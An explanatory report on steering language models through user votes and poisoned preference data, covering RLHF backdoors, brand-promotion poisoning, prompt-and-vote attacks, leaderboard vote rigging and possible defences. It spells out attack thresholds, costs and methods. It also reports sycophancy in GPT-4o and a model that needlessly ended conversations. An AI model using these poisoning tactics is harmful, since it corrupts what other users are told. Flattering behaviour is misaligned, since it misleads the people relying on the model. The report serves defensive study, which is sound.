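The last column shows an unintended effect. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training on hearts made the model end conversations unnecessarily, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user in reply to gibberish. The model's helpfulness score also fell, by 4 per cent at the lower weight on hearts and 16 per cent at the higher. Since the three versions were otherwise trained identically, the differences between them are good evidence that some users' reactions can change the responses other users get.

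### The formulas behind preference tuning

Preference tuning means training a language model to make responses that people rated well more likely and responses they rated badly less likely. When the data are comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses, developers often fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

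*r* is the score of a response, and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will prefer each response half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73 per cent will prefer A, and if it is higher by 2.2, 90 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Meta's helpfulness model used this formula. Its heart model estimated the probability that a response would receive a heart, because it dealt with single responses rather than pairs.

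Developers can also train the language model on votes directly, without a reward model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, give the formulas for two such methods. Both start from how much training has changed the probability of a response *y*:

$$d(y) = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

where *π* is the probability that the model will write that response to the given prompt. If training raises it from 2 to 4 per cent, *d* is ln 2, or 0.69.

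Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋, it minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_+) - d(y_-)]\big)$$

The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with *β* times *d* in place of the score, so the language model in effect serves as its own reward model. The constant *β* controls how far the votes can move the model from its old behaviour. With a larger *β*, a smaller change is enough to fit the votes.

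Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) suits thumbs votes better because it doesn't need pairs. Its loss for a single response is

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[d(y) - z]\big)$$

where *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and *z* measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the old one. A thumbs-up pushes the model to make that response more likely, and a thumbs-down pushes it to make the response less likely. The push is strongest while *d* is close to *z* and fades as the response's probability moves further in the direction of the vote.

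Neither formula has a term for the person who voted, so unless the developer corrects for this, 50 votes from one account count as much as 50 votes from different people.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals the company uses to train its models. Its help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, says that if a person who has opted out of training gives this feedback, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, the company doesn't train on data from business customers, so the feedback it uses comes largely from consumer accounts, which are also the easiest for an attacker to open.

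Anthropic has a similar policy for its Claude models. When someone votes, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use it for training, according to *Is my data used for model training?* It separates the feedback from the person's user ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with their other conversations. This protects privacy but could make coordinated voting harder to find, because most of the detectors described earlier look for patterns across everything an account has done. Anthropic could still check for unusual voting before it removes the ID, or keep another identifier for that purpose.

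European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists conversations that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons among the data Anthropic may use. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI states that it did not train the model on interactions with that same model, presumably because the model had not yet been released. OpenAI states that it did use interactions with its other products, and names ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but does not mention votes.

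In these documents, OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how many votes they use, how much a vote counts compared with other training signals, whether they limit votes per account, or how they look for coordinated voting. The European Commission designed its template for the summaries as only a "common minimal baseline", and the template doesn't ask for most of this information. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 summaries and found vague and incomplete information. The secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether one would work.

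Even sincere feedback is difficult to filter. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied corrections that people typed during conversations. A language model judged that only 47.9 per cent of these corrections should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is describing their own needs, not correcting a mistake in the recipe.

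Don-Yehiya and colleagues also put errors into correct answers, had models repair them with and without a user's feedback, and asked another model to judge which repair was better. When only the repair made with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it 81 per cent of the time if a small model had made the repairs, but only 55 per cent if a stronger model had. The errors that the stronger model couldn't fix without feedback were often also hard for the judge to recognise. A developer who used a language model to decide which feedback to trust might therefore discard some of the most useful corrections, just as a strict filter on a recommender removes genuine customers with unusual tastes.

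### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Votes can change a widely used model for the worse without any attacker. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

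OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made its model more sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so the votes probably made the problem worse.

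OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy votes caused. Meta's experiment is better evidence that feedback alone can change a model's tone, because only the weight on hearts varied. With more weight on hearts, the responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks.

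Users' opinions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, with good results. Such trials measure thumbs votes, preferences between pairs of responses, and how much people use the model. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. If people tend to upvote flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them may pass a trial that relies on their votes.

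Detecting fake accounts would not have helped, since nothing in OpenAI's description of the incident suggests that the votes were insincere. The company noticed the problem within days because the change affected conversations on many subjects. A change that affected only the answers to one obscure question would be much harder to notice.

### Two hundred hostile votes

The effect of a coordinated group depends heavily on how many other people have voted on the same question. Suppose users compare two answers, A and B, and a developer fits the reward separately for each question. The Bradley–Terry margin that best fits the votes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B, because this makes the predicted share of votes for A match the actual share. If 90 people prefer A and 10 prefer B, the margin is ln 9, or about 2.20.

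Now a group casts 200 votes for B:

| Question | Honest votes, A to B | Margin before | All votes, A to B | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 90 to 10 | 2.20 | 90 to 210 | −0.85 |
| Common | 90,000 to 10,000 | 2.20 | 90,000 to 10,200 | 2.18 |

The margin on the rare question becomes negative, so training would now favour B, but the same votes hardly matter on the common question. Reversing the result would take more than 80 hostile votes on the rare question and more than 80,000 on the common one. The 200 votes are only 0.2 per cent of all the votes on the two questions, so an operator looking at the total would see almost nothing. Items with few ratings are vulnerable in recommenders for the same reason.

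The sign of the margin can matter more than its size. In DPO, fitting the votes exactly changes the log-odds between the two answers by the margin divided by *β*. If the old model gave A and B equally often and *β* is 0.1, an exact fit after the attack on the rare question would make the new model give B about 4,800 times as often as A, even though 30 per cent of the votes were for A. Training normally stops well short of an exact fit, but it can still turn a modest majority into a much stronger tendency to give the majority's answer.

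Real models also generalise across questions, which the example leaves out. Because the same weights produce every answer, honest votes on related questions may counteract the hostile ones, and hostile votes may also affect answers to questions the group never asked. In experiments on poisoned feedback, Hillel and colleagues found that false claims could carry over to differently worded questions, and that an attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned votes than on their share of the data.

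### How the two systems correspond

Han and colleagues say that recommenders, which have long learned from clicks and likes, inspired their method. The main parts of the two systems correspond as follows:

| Part | Recommender | Language model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Its ratings form one profile | Each vote can be a separate training example |
| Item | A product in a catalogue | A response to a prompt, or a claim or habit that appears in many responses |
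| Neighbour | A user or item with similar ratings | No stored neighbours, but training on one prompt affects similar ones |
| Prediction | An estimated rating, which decides what the user sees | A reward score during training, then the probability of each response |
| Channel between users | Similarities between ratings, or shared latent factors | Shared weights |

Among the recommenders, matrix factorisation is the most similar to DPO and KTO, because everyone's ratings help to fit the factors that describe an item. Nearest-neighbour prediction is less similar, because neither DPO nor KTO compares the voter with other users. Eve's votes would therefore have an effect without any filler activity, which would matter only for avoiding detection. Accounts with only one or two ratings had little effect on the recommenders trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, but an account that casts a single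 vote on a chatbot's response could have as much influence per vote as any other.

Language models are harder to steer than recommender systems in some ways. Developers train in batches and can inspect the data first, whereas YouTube acted on planted viewing histories almost at once. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. An attacker might wait months for a result and still not know which votes had contributed, so they couldn't adjust the attack step by step, as AGAS did by watching its target's rank. The developer can also test a new version before releasing it and withdraw it afterwards.

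Votes are also only one signal among several. In Meta's training, hearts had a weight of at most 0.3, while helpfulness and safety had a combined weight of 1.0. The low weight offers less protection than it appears to, because Meta used each reward model on its own set of prompts. The helpfulness and safety models did not score the responses that the heart model scored, so they could limit the effect of hearts only through what the language model learned from other prompts.

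Other differences favour the attacker. A language model uses one set of weights for everyone, while a recommender makes a separate prediction for each person. In some recommenders, Alice's own ratings limit how much fake profiles affect her, but her votes on a chatbot's responses don't give her this protection. The chatbot may remember her preferences and adapt to her instructions, but other users' votes have still changed the underlying model.

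The person who votes on a chatbot's response also writes the prompt. A customer can usually rate only what a shop already sells, but a chatbot user can ask about a subject on which hardly anyone else has voted. The wording of the prompt also influences the response the user rates. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiments had both of these advantages, but could not write the response or edit the training data.

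Finally, a language model has no fixed catalogue of targets to audit. A film site can list its films and check each one for a sudden run of high ratings, as Williams did with control charts. A false claim about a company could appear in answers about investing, news summaries or a student's essay, each requested in many different ways. A developer would have to recognise that all these responses contain the claim before it could count suspicious votes for it.

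## Experiments on steering language models through feedback

To test such attacks, researchers corrupt some feedback, train a language model on it and check what the model writes. The results depend heavily on what the attacker controls. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, the attacker could relabel the training data or write part of it, as a dishonest contractor might. In a 2025 experiment, the attacker could only write prompts and vote on responses, as any chatbot user can.

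### Raters who mislabel responses

Developers pay people to compare pairs of responses and say which is better. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated raters who lie, using a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons in which raters had picked the less harmful of two responses. In some comparisons, the researchers added a secret word to the prompt and reversed the choice, labeling the more harmful response as the less harmful one.

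This kind of attack, called a backdoor, is meant to make the model behave normally until someone types the secret word, or trigger, and then comply with any harmful request. The table shows how often the reward model, with 7 billion weights, scored the safer response higher. The numbers of comparisons for 1, 3 and 5 per cent are calculated from the dataset's size.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Number | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
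|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model rated the harmful response higher more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a developer wouldn't have noticed the problem from the usual tests.

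Corrupting the language model itself took about ten times as many comparisons. The backdoor appeared only when 5 per cent of the data were poisoned, in models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. This is probably because the attacker does not control what the language model writes during training. If the model never gives a harmful response to a prompt containing the trigger, the corrupted reward model has no such response to reward. An attack limited to one subject, murder, succeeded with 3 per cent of the data poisoned but had little effect on other subjects.

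Rando and Tramèr thought 5 per cent might be impractical for a real attacker and called the training method surprisingly robust, even though their set-up favoured the attacker in some ways. Nobody checked the labels, and the developer used the same prompts to train both the reward model and the language model.

DPO, which trains the language model on comparisons without a reward model, was easier to attack. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, used the same data and the same kind of backdoor. When they poisoned comparisons at random, they too needed to poison 4 to 5 per cent of them. Poisoning 0.5 per cent had a similar effect when they chose comparisons that a cleanly trained copy of the model had learned especially strongly. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average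 was 3.42 with 0.5 per cent chosen this way, 3.43 with 4 per cent chosen at random and 2.26 with 0.5 per cent chosen at random.

An outsider would find it hard to pick the best comparisons to poison, because they differed from model to model. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, the other two models tested. Mistral and Gemma had 22 per cent of their top 0.5 per cent in common. Attackers who optimise fake profiles against a substitute recommender have the same difficulty.

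The trigger also made a large difference. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model more harmful on every prompt, with no secret word to trigger it. Poisoning a carefully chosen quarter of the data had about as much effect as poisoning a random half, and both had less effect than a random attack with a trigger. These figures matter more for coordinated steering than the 0.5 per cent, because a backdoor mainly serves an attacker who will type the trigger later. A group that wants to change what other people read can't expect them to type a secret word.

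### Getting a model to mention a company

Steering what a model tells the public without using a trigger is more feasible when the aim is narrower. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. Their attacker added comparisons in which the preferred response contained the desired mention and the rejected one either lacked it or expressed the opposite opinion.

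The researchers poisoned two datasets. They added 2,000 comparisons (4.6 per cent) to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, and 3,500 (1 per cent) to a set of 349,000 comparisons from Reddit, where the preferences reflected users' upvotes and downvotes. They also placed some of the responses the attacker wanted among the examples that the language model learned to imitate before preference tuning.

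Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two opinions and two datasets, and 18 succeeded. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more frequent during training and appeared in at least 10 per cent of the final responses. In 10 of the 12 attempts to promote a target, at least 95 per cent of the model's responses contained praise for the target, even when the question was unrelated. Negative opinions were harder to plant, and in five of those 12 attacks the desired mention appeared in 3 per cent of the final responses or fewer.

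The training method helps to explain how 1 per cent of the data could have such an effect. For each prompt, the language model wrote 32 responses, and the researchers trained it further on the one that the reward model scored highest. They did this three times. Suppose 5 per cent of the model's responses praise Coca-Cola, and the corrupted reward model always prefers those. The chance that at least one of the 32 does so is

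$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%$$

so about 81 per cent of the examples for the next stage of training praise Coca-Cola. If the model learns to do so equally often, nearly every winning response in the second round will too.

This amplification requires a language model that already mentions the target in some of its responses. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that corrupting only the reward model would probably work only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5 per cent of responses. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing attacks that corrupted both stages. They also used a clean reward model to score the poisoned model's responses, and it seldom picked responses that mentioned the target unless most of them did. An attack is therefore much weaker if the two stages use data from different sources.

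The attacks above used only a few models, but Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran the same attack on 22, the largest with 32 billion weights. They poisoned 3 per cent of the comparisons so that the model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration whenever the prompt ended with a particular everyday question. For some of the models, the table shows how much the attack raised the share of responses to these prompts that mentioned the target, in percentage points averaged over the four targets.

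| Model family | Weights (billions) | Increase in mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Llama 2 | 7 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 | 54.0 |

The larger Llama 2 model was less vulnerable than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen models were mostly more vulnerable. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model, and results from one model are weak evidence about another. The choice of target mattered as much. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the attack added 96 percentage points for Trump but only 4 for Tesla, so a team that tested only one of these targets could have badly misjudged how vulnerable the model was.

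Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01 to 5 per cent. For Tesla on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, they fitted the formula

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where *f* is the fraction of responses that mention Tesla and *r* is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behaviour, but their own formula suggests otherwise:

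| Poisoned share | Predicted share of responses mentioning Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |

Small amounts have almost no effect here, and the effect becomes noticeable only above about 1 per cent. The formula's prediction for 3 per cent is close to the measured increase of 5.6 percentage points, but the formula does not hold generally. For Trump on the same model, it fits less well, and at 3 per cent it predicts that more than 100 per cent of responses will mention him. A different trigger also raised the Tesla figure from 6 to 97 percentage points with the same 3 per cent of data, so the threshold depends on details that an attacker may get wrong.

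*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a 2026 paper, tested DPO with one comparison in ten poisoned to teach the model to express a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. The attack worked to some extent on both models tested. The models tended to rate the poisoned response above the alternative, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

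### An attacker who can only prompt and vote

Hillel and colleagues tested whether prompts and votes alone are enough to steer a model. Their simulated attacker words prompts so that the model sometimes makes a false claim without being told to, then upvotes responses that contain the claim and downvotes those that don't. If the developer trains on those votes, the model may learn to repeat the claim to people who ask ordinary questions about the subject.

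Researchers tried to teach a model with 7 billion weights three things: that certain invented animals exist, that certain false financial news is true, and that it should write code with a particular security flaw. They trained it with KTO, a method that learns from single votes. In forced-choice tests, the model had to pick between a true and a false statement, or between safe and unsafe code. In open-ended tests, it answered in its own words.

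| What the attacker promoted | Poisoned examples | Other examples | Test | Result after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 | 1,800 | Forced choice | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | Forced choice | 81% |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | Forced choice | 73% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Forced choice | 53% |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Open-ended | 60% |
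| Invented facts | 5,000 | 5,000 | Open-ended | 16% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about an invented animal 5 per cent of the time and the false news 34 per cent of the time. It scored about the same on a general knowledge test before and after the attack, so the test would not have revealed it.

With two options, a model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so the forced-choice figures are less alarming than they look. A rise in wrong answers from 5 to 51 per cent means that the attack removed the model's preference for the truth. Only the 65 per cent result shows that the model came to prefer the falsehood. The 73 per cent result for false news is stronger, because it is well above chance and the poisoned examples were only about 1 per cent of the data.

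The attack mostly failed to spread false facts in open-ended answers, which are closer to what people see when they use a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10, 30 or 40 per cent poisoned, and in every case the model went back to its original answers about the invented animals and the financial news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 per cent of its answers repeated the invention.

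With insecure code, by contrast, 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the flaw appear in 60 per cent of open-ended answers. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it has already learned than to teach it a claim that contradicts its training. The training data presumably included plenty of code with this flaw, and both versions of the code did what the user asked. If this explanation is right, a coordinated group would find it easier to change which of several familiar products a chatbot suggests than to make it repeat an invented scandal about one of them.

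For comparison, Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write the poisoned examples directly. With the same 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of forced choices and repeated it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model false facts quite easily. The voting attacker was less successful because they had to reward responses to contrived prompts and hope that the effect would carry over to ordinary ones.

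The attack was also much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to KTO's, but they report 11 per cent for forced choices and 5 per cent for open-ended answers. It is unclear from their wording whether the 11 per cent is the final rate or the increase, but either way it is far below the 51 to 65 per cent reported for KTO on the same data. The result shows that DPO isn't immune to the attack, but not that an attack would be worth the effort.

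The experiment left out much of the process by which a user's vote would affect a commercial model. The researchers generated the votes themselves instead of casting them on a website, and every vote went into the training data. They used no separate reward model and no competing reward for accuracy or safety, and they set no limit on votes per account. They checked their results on a second model of similar size. GPT-5 produced the false claim in response to such prompts 43 per cent of the time, but the researchers did not train it on the votes. The GPT-5 test therefore shows only that the first step of the attack, getting the model to produce the false claim, works on a more capable model.

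### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Large chatbots are safer from this kind of attack than small ones if an attacker needs a fixed share of the votes rather than a fixed number. If the share is 1 per cent, an attacker needs 100,000 votes to steer a service with 10 million, but only 1,000 to steer one with 100,000. If a few hundred votes are enough regardless of the total, the larger service is just as easy to steer.

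Most of the experiments can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more, because the dataset stayed the same size and the two rose together. Rando and Tramèr thought the share mattered more. With 3 per cent of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked if the language model was trained on the prompts twice, but it was weaker than with 5 per cent and a single pass, even though the total number of poisoned prompts used in training was higher (about 2,550 compared with 2,130). However, half of the 2,550 were repeats, which may teach a model less than new examples. The run with 5 per cent had about 850 more distinct poisoned examples, so either the number or the share could explain the result.

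The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough for every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

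Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The forced-choice results of Hillel and colleagues also fit this pattern.

These results make sense if the clean data contain nothing relevant to the attacked behaviour. Clean documents never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does not teach the model to respond to it normally. Similarly, the ordinary feedback that Hillel and colleagues mixed in came from a general-purpose dataset that probably never mentioned the invented animals. They suggest this is why clean feedback could not cancel out the poisoned votes.

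Honest votes on the attacked question, however, would matter, because in the earlier example of 200 hostile votes, the effect depended on the group's share of the votes on that question. So the two findings may not conflict. A fixed number of votes could be enough on a subject that nobody else rates and far too few on one that thousands of people rate. Neither team tested this by varying the amount of honest feedback on the attacked question.

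Commercial developers also don't necessarily train on every vote. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 hearts, as Meta did. If it draws them at random from 1 million, about 25 of an attacker's 250 hearts will be included, but only two or three will be if it draws them from 10 million. Souly and colleagues kept every poisoned document in the training data, so they didn't test this kind of dilution. When a developer samples votes, the attacker's share of the whole pool matters again, even on subjects that nobody else has rated.

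Other differences make 250 a poor guide to the number of votes an attacker would need. An attacker in pretraining writes the whole document, whereas a voter depends on what the model says. The results of Pathmanathan and colleagues also show that a meaningless trigger is easier to learn than a change in the answers to ordinary questions. Backdoors may not last, either. When Souly and colleagues continued training one type of poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

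### Rigging a public leaderboard

Votes can also affect which model people choose, without changing the models themselves. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to rank the models from these votes. Companies have a motive to cheat because they get free publicity when their models rise in the ranking.

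An attacker can raise a company's model in the rankings by voting for it whenever it appears, but this requires recognising its answers and waiting for it to come up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a better strategy of voting in every comparison, including those between two other models. Because the ratings all depend on each other, a vote for a weak model against a close rival lowers the rival's rating and can move the company's model above it.

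The paper tests both strategies in a simulation built from about 23,000 real votes on 25 models, without casting votes on the site. Rigging every comparison worked better than rigging only those that included the attacker's model, even though the simulation let an attacker using the simpler strategy recognise that model perfectly.

A rough calculation shows why the extra comparisons help. If the site pairs 25 models at random, each appears in 8 per cent of the comparisons, or about 1,840 of the 23,000. Suppose the attacker's model has won 50 per cent of its comparisons and the model just above it has won 51 per cent, against opponents of similar strength. The attacker's model needs about 38 more wins to catch up. Since it appears in only 8 per cent of comparisons, the attacker has to go through about 470 comparisons to cast those votes. If the attacker can also vote against the rival, nearly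 16 per cent of comparisons are useful, and about 240 are enough.

This makes the attack faster and harder to notice. An operator who suspects a company of cheating would naturally check the votes for that company's model, but in this example, half of the rigged votes would be in comparisons that didn't include that model.

The number of honest votes matters more on a leaderboard than in the language-model experiments, because every honest vote on the attacker's model or its rival directly affects their ratings. If both models had ten times as many votes and the same rating gap, the attacker would need about 380 wins instead of 38. New models have the fewest votes, so their ratings are the easiest to change.

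## Which recommender defences carry over to language models

A developer that trains on votes could try most of the defences that recommenders use, such as looking for suspicious accounts, limiting each account's influence, or training in a way that tolerates bad data. Researchers have tested some of these defences on leaderboards or on data with random errors, but much less against an attacker who can only write prompts and vote. Hillel and colleagues, who simulated such an attacker, call for stronger defences but do not test any.

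### Looking for suspicious voters

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with Chatbot Arena's developers, tests whether a site can recognise dishonest voters by their choices. The method uses past votes to estimate how often ordinary users prefer each model. It then calculates how likely an ordinary user would be to cast the same votes as a given account, and flags the account if fewer than 1 per cent of simulated ordinary users cast votes at least as unlikely.

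This test caught attackers who always voted for their own model and chose at random in other comparisons. Attackers who followed the site's public ranking in those other comparisons easily avoided it. The researchers then simulated a site that published a ranking with random errors, so that anyone who copied it would stand out. Larger errors exposed more attackers but made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

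A chatbot's feedback buttons have no public ranking for attackers to copy, so attackers would have to guess what ordinary votes look like. They could guess well by using the chatbot normally most of the time. A detection test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million honest voters, which is far too many for a large service.

Searching for groups of accounts that vote alike is more promising, because accounts promoting the same claim must all vote on responses about it. A chatbot has no catalogue of items, so the developer would first have to sort responses by subject and claim. The developer could then look for a claim that suddenly gains support from a small set of accounts. A news event can also produce a sudden rise in votes, so someone would have to check whether the prompts were ordinary questions or contrived ones. The evidence for group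 detectors comes from recommenders, where the newest attacks evaded most of them.

### A cap on each account

A cap on votes doesn't require the developer to identify anyone. Suppose that 200 poisoned votes are enough to change a model's answer, which is the number Hillel and colleagues used in most of their experiments. If the developer counts at most five votes from each account, the attacker needs 200 ÷ 5 = 40 accounts. The leaderboard researchers express the cost of such an attack as

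$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}}$$

where *N* is the number of votes needed, *m* is the cap, and the two *c* terms are the prices of an account and of a single vote. The brackets mean rounding up. (Their full formula adds about $440 for software that recognises which model wrote an answer, but someone steering a chatbot already knows which model they are using.)

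The table uses invented prices for accounts and assumes that voting itself is free:

| Votes counted per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 per account | Cost at $20 per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $2 | $20 |
| 20 | 10 | $20 | $200 |
| 5 | 40 | $80 | $800 |
| 1 | 200 | $400 | $4,000 |

The cap helps only if accounts are expensive, because a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product could easily afford $80. Requiring a phone number or an established social media profile raises the price for an attacker who needs 40 of them, while most honest users already have one. However, the leaderboard researchers mention that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous.

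The effect of a cap also depends on the period it covers. If the cap is five votes a week and the developer collects votes for ten weeks, each account can cast 50 votes, so an attacker who needs 200 votes needs four accounts. The leaderboard researchers suggest basing the limit on ordinary use, such as the median number of actions per user, but a cap at the median could restrict up to half of the honest users. A separate cap for each subject would affect fewer of them, because even an enthusiastic user rarely votes many times on one obscure claim. With a cap of one vote per subject, the attacker would need 200 accounts.

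Random sampling further multiplies the number of accounts an attacker needs. If the developer trains on one vote in ten, the attacker needs about 400 accounts under the five-vote cap. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, formally limits one contributor's influence, but the limit loosens as the attacker adds accounts.

None of these defences stops 40 real people acting together with one account each. The leaderboard researchers acknowledge that a rich enough attacker could avoid detection altogether by hiring many users to cast legitimate votes.

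### Giving some raters more weight

A developer could make accounts earn influence instead of counting them all equally. The influence limiter does this by checking other people's ratings against those of the person receiving the recommendations. This is harder with a chatbot, because it writes a new response each time and two people rarely rate the same one. The developer would probably have to compare users' votes with its own experts' judgements on a sample of responses. An attacker could then build up a good record on easy questions and use it to support a false claim, which is also possible under the influence limiter.

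Another option is to trust raters whose judgements are consistent, but this can change the standard that the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated how harmful content was on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It is not yet known whether leaving them out would produce a better reward model. Consistency is also poor evidence of honesty, since 40 accounts that always support the same claim may be very consistent.

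Trusted raters could be most useful on rarely asked questions. In the earlier example, honest users preferred answer A by 90 votes to 10 until a group cast 200 votes for B. Suppose the developer adds votes from trusted raters, counts each one ten times, and finds that 90 per cent of them also prefer A. With 15 such raters, the totals are level:

A: 90 + (15 × 10 × 0.9) = 225

B: 210 + (15 × 10 × 0.1) = 225

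Enough judgements from trusted raters would restore the honest majority on a rare question, but there are too many rare questions to cover. Collecting 16 judgements on each of 10,000 questions would take 160,000, and an attacker can easily think of another obscure subject. Consulting trusted raters only when users' votes would reverse the model's current answer would require fewer judgements, although a group might still strengthen a tendency the model already has.

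### Training that allows for wrong labels

The defences so far act on accounts. Researchers have also changed the training method itself, so that it can learn from data in which some labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each comparison has the same probability *ε* of having its label reversed at random. The developer must know this probability or estimate it, and it must be below one half. They replace the ordinary DPO loss *L* with

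$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_+, y_-) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(y_-, y_+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where *y*₊ is the response labelled as better and *y*₋ the one labelled as worse. The second term is the loss the comparison would have if its label were reversed, and subtracting it cancels the effect of the wrong labels on average. In exchange, the method needs roughly 1 ÷ (1 − 2*ε*)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. That is about 1.6 times as much if 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as much if 40 per cent are.

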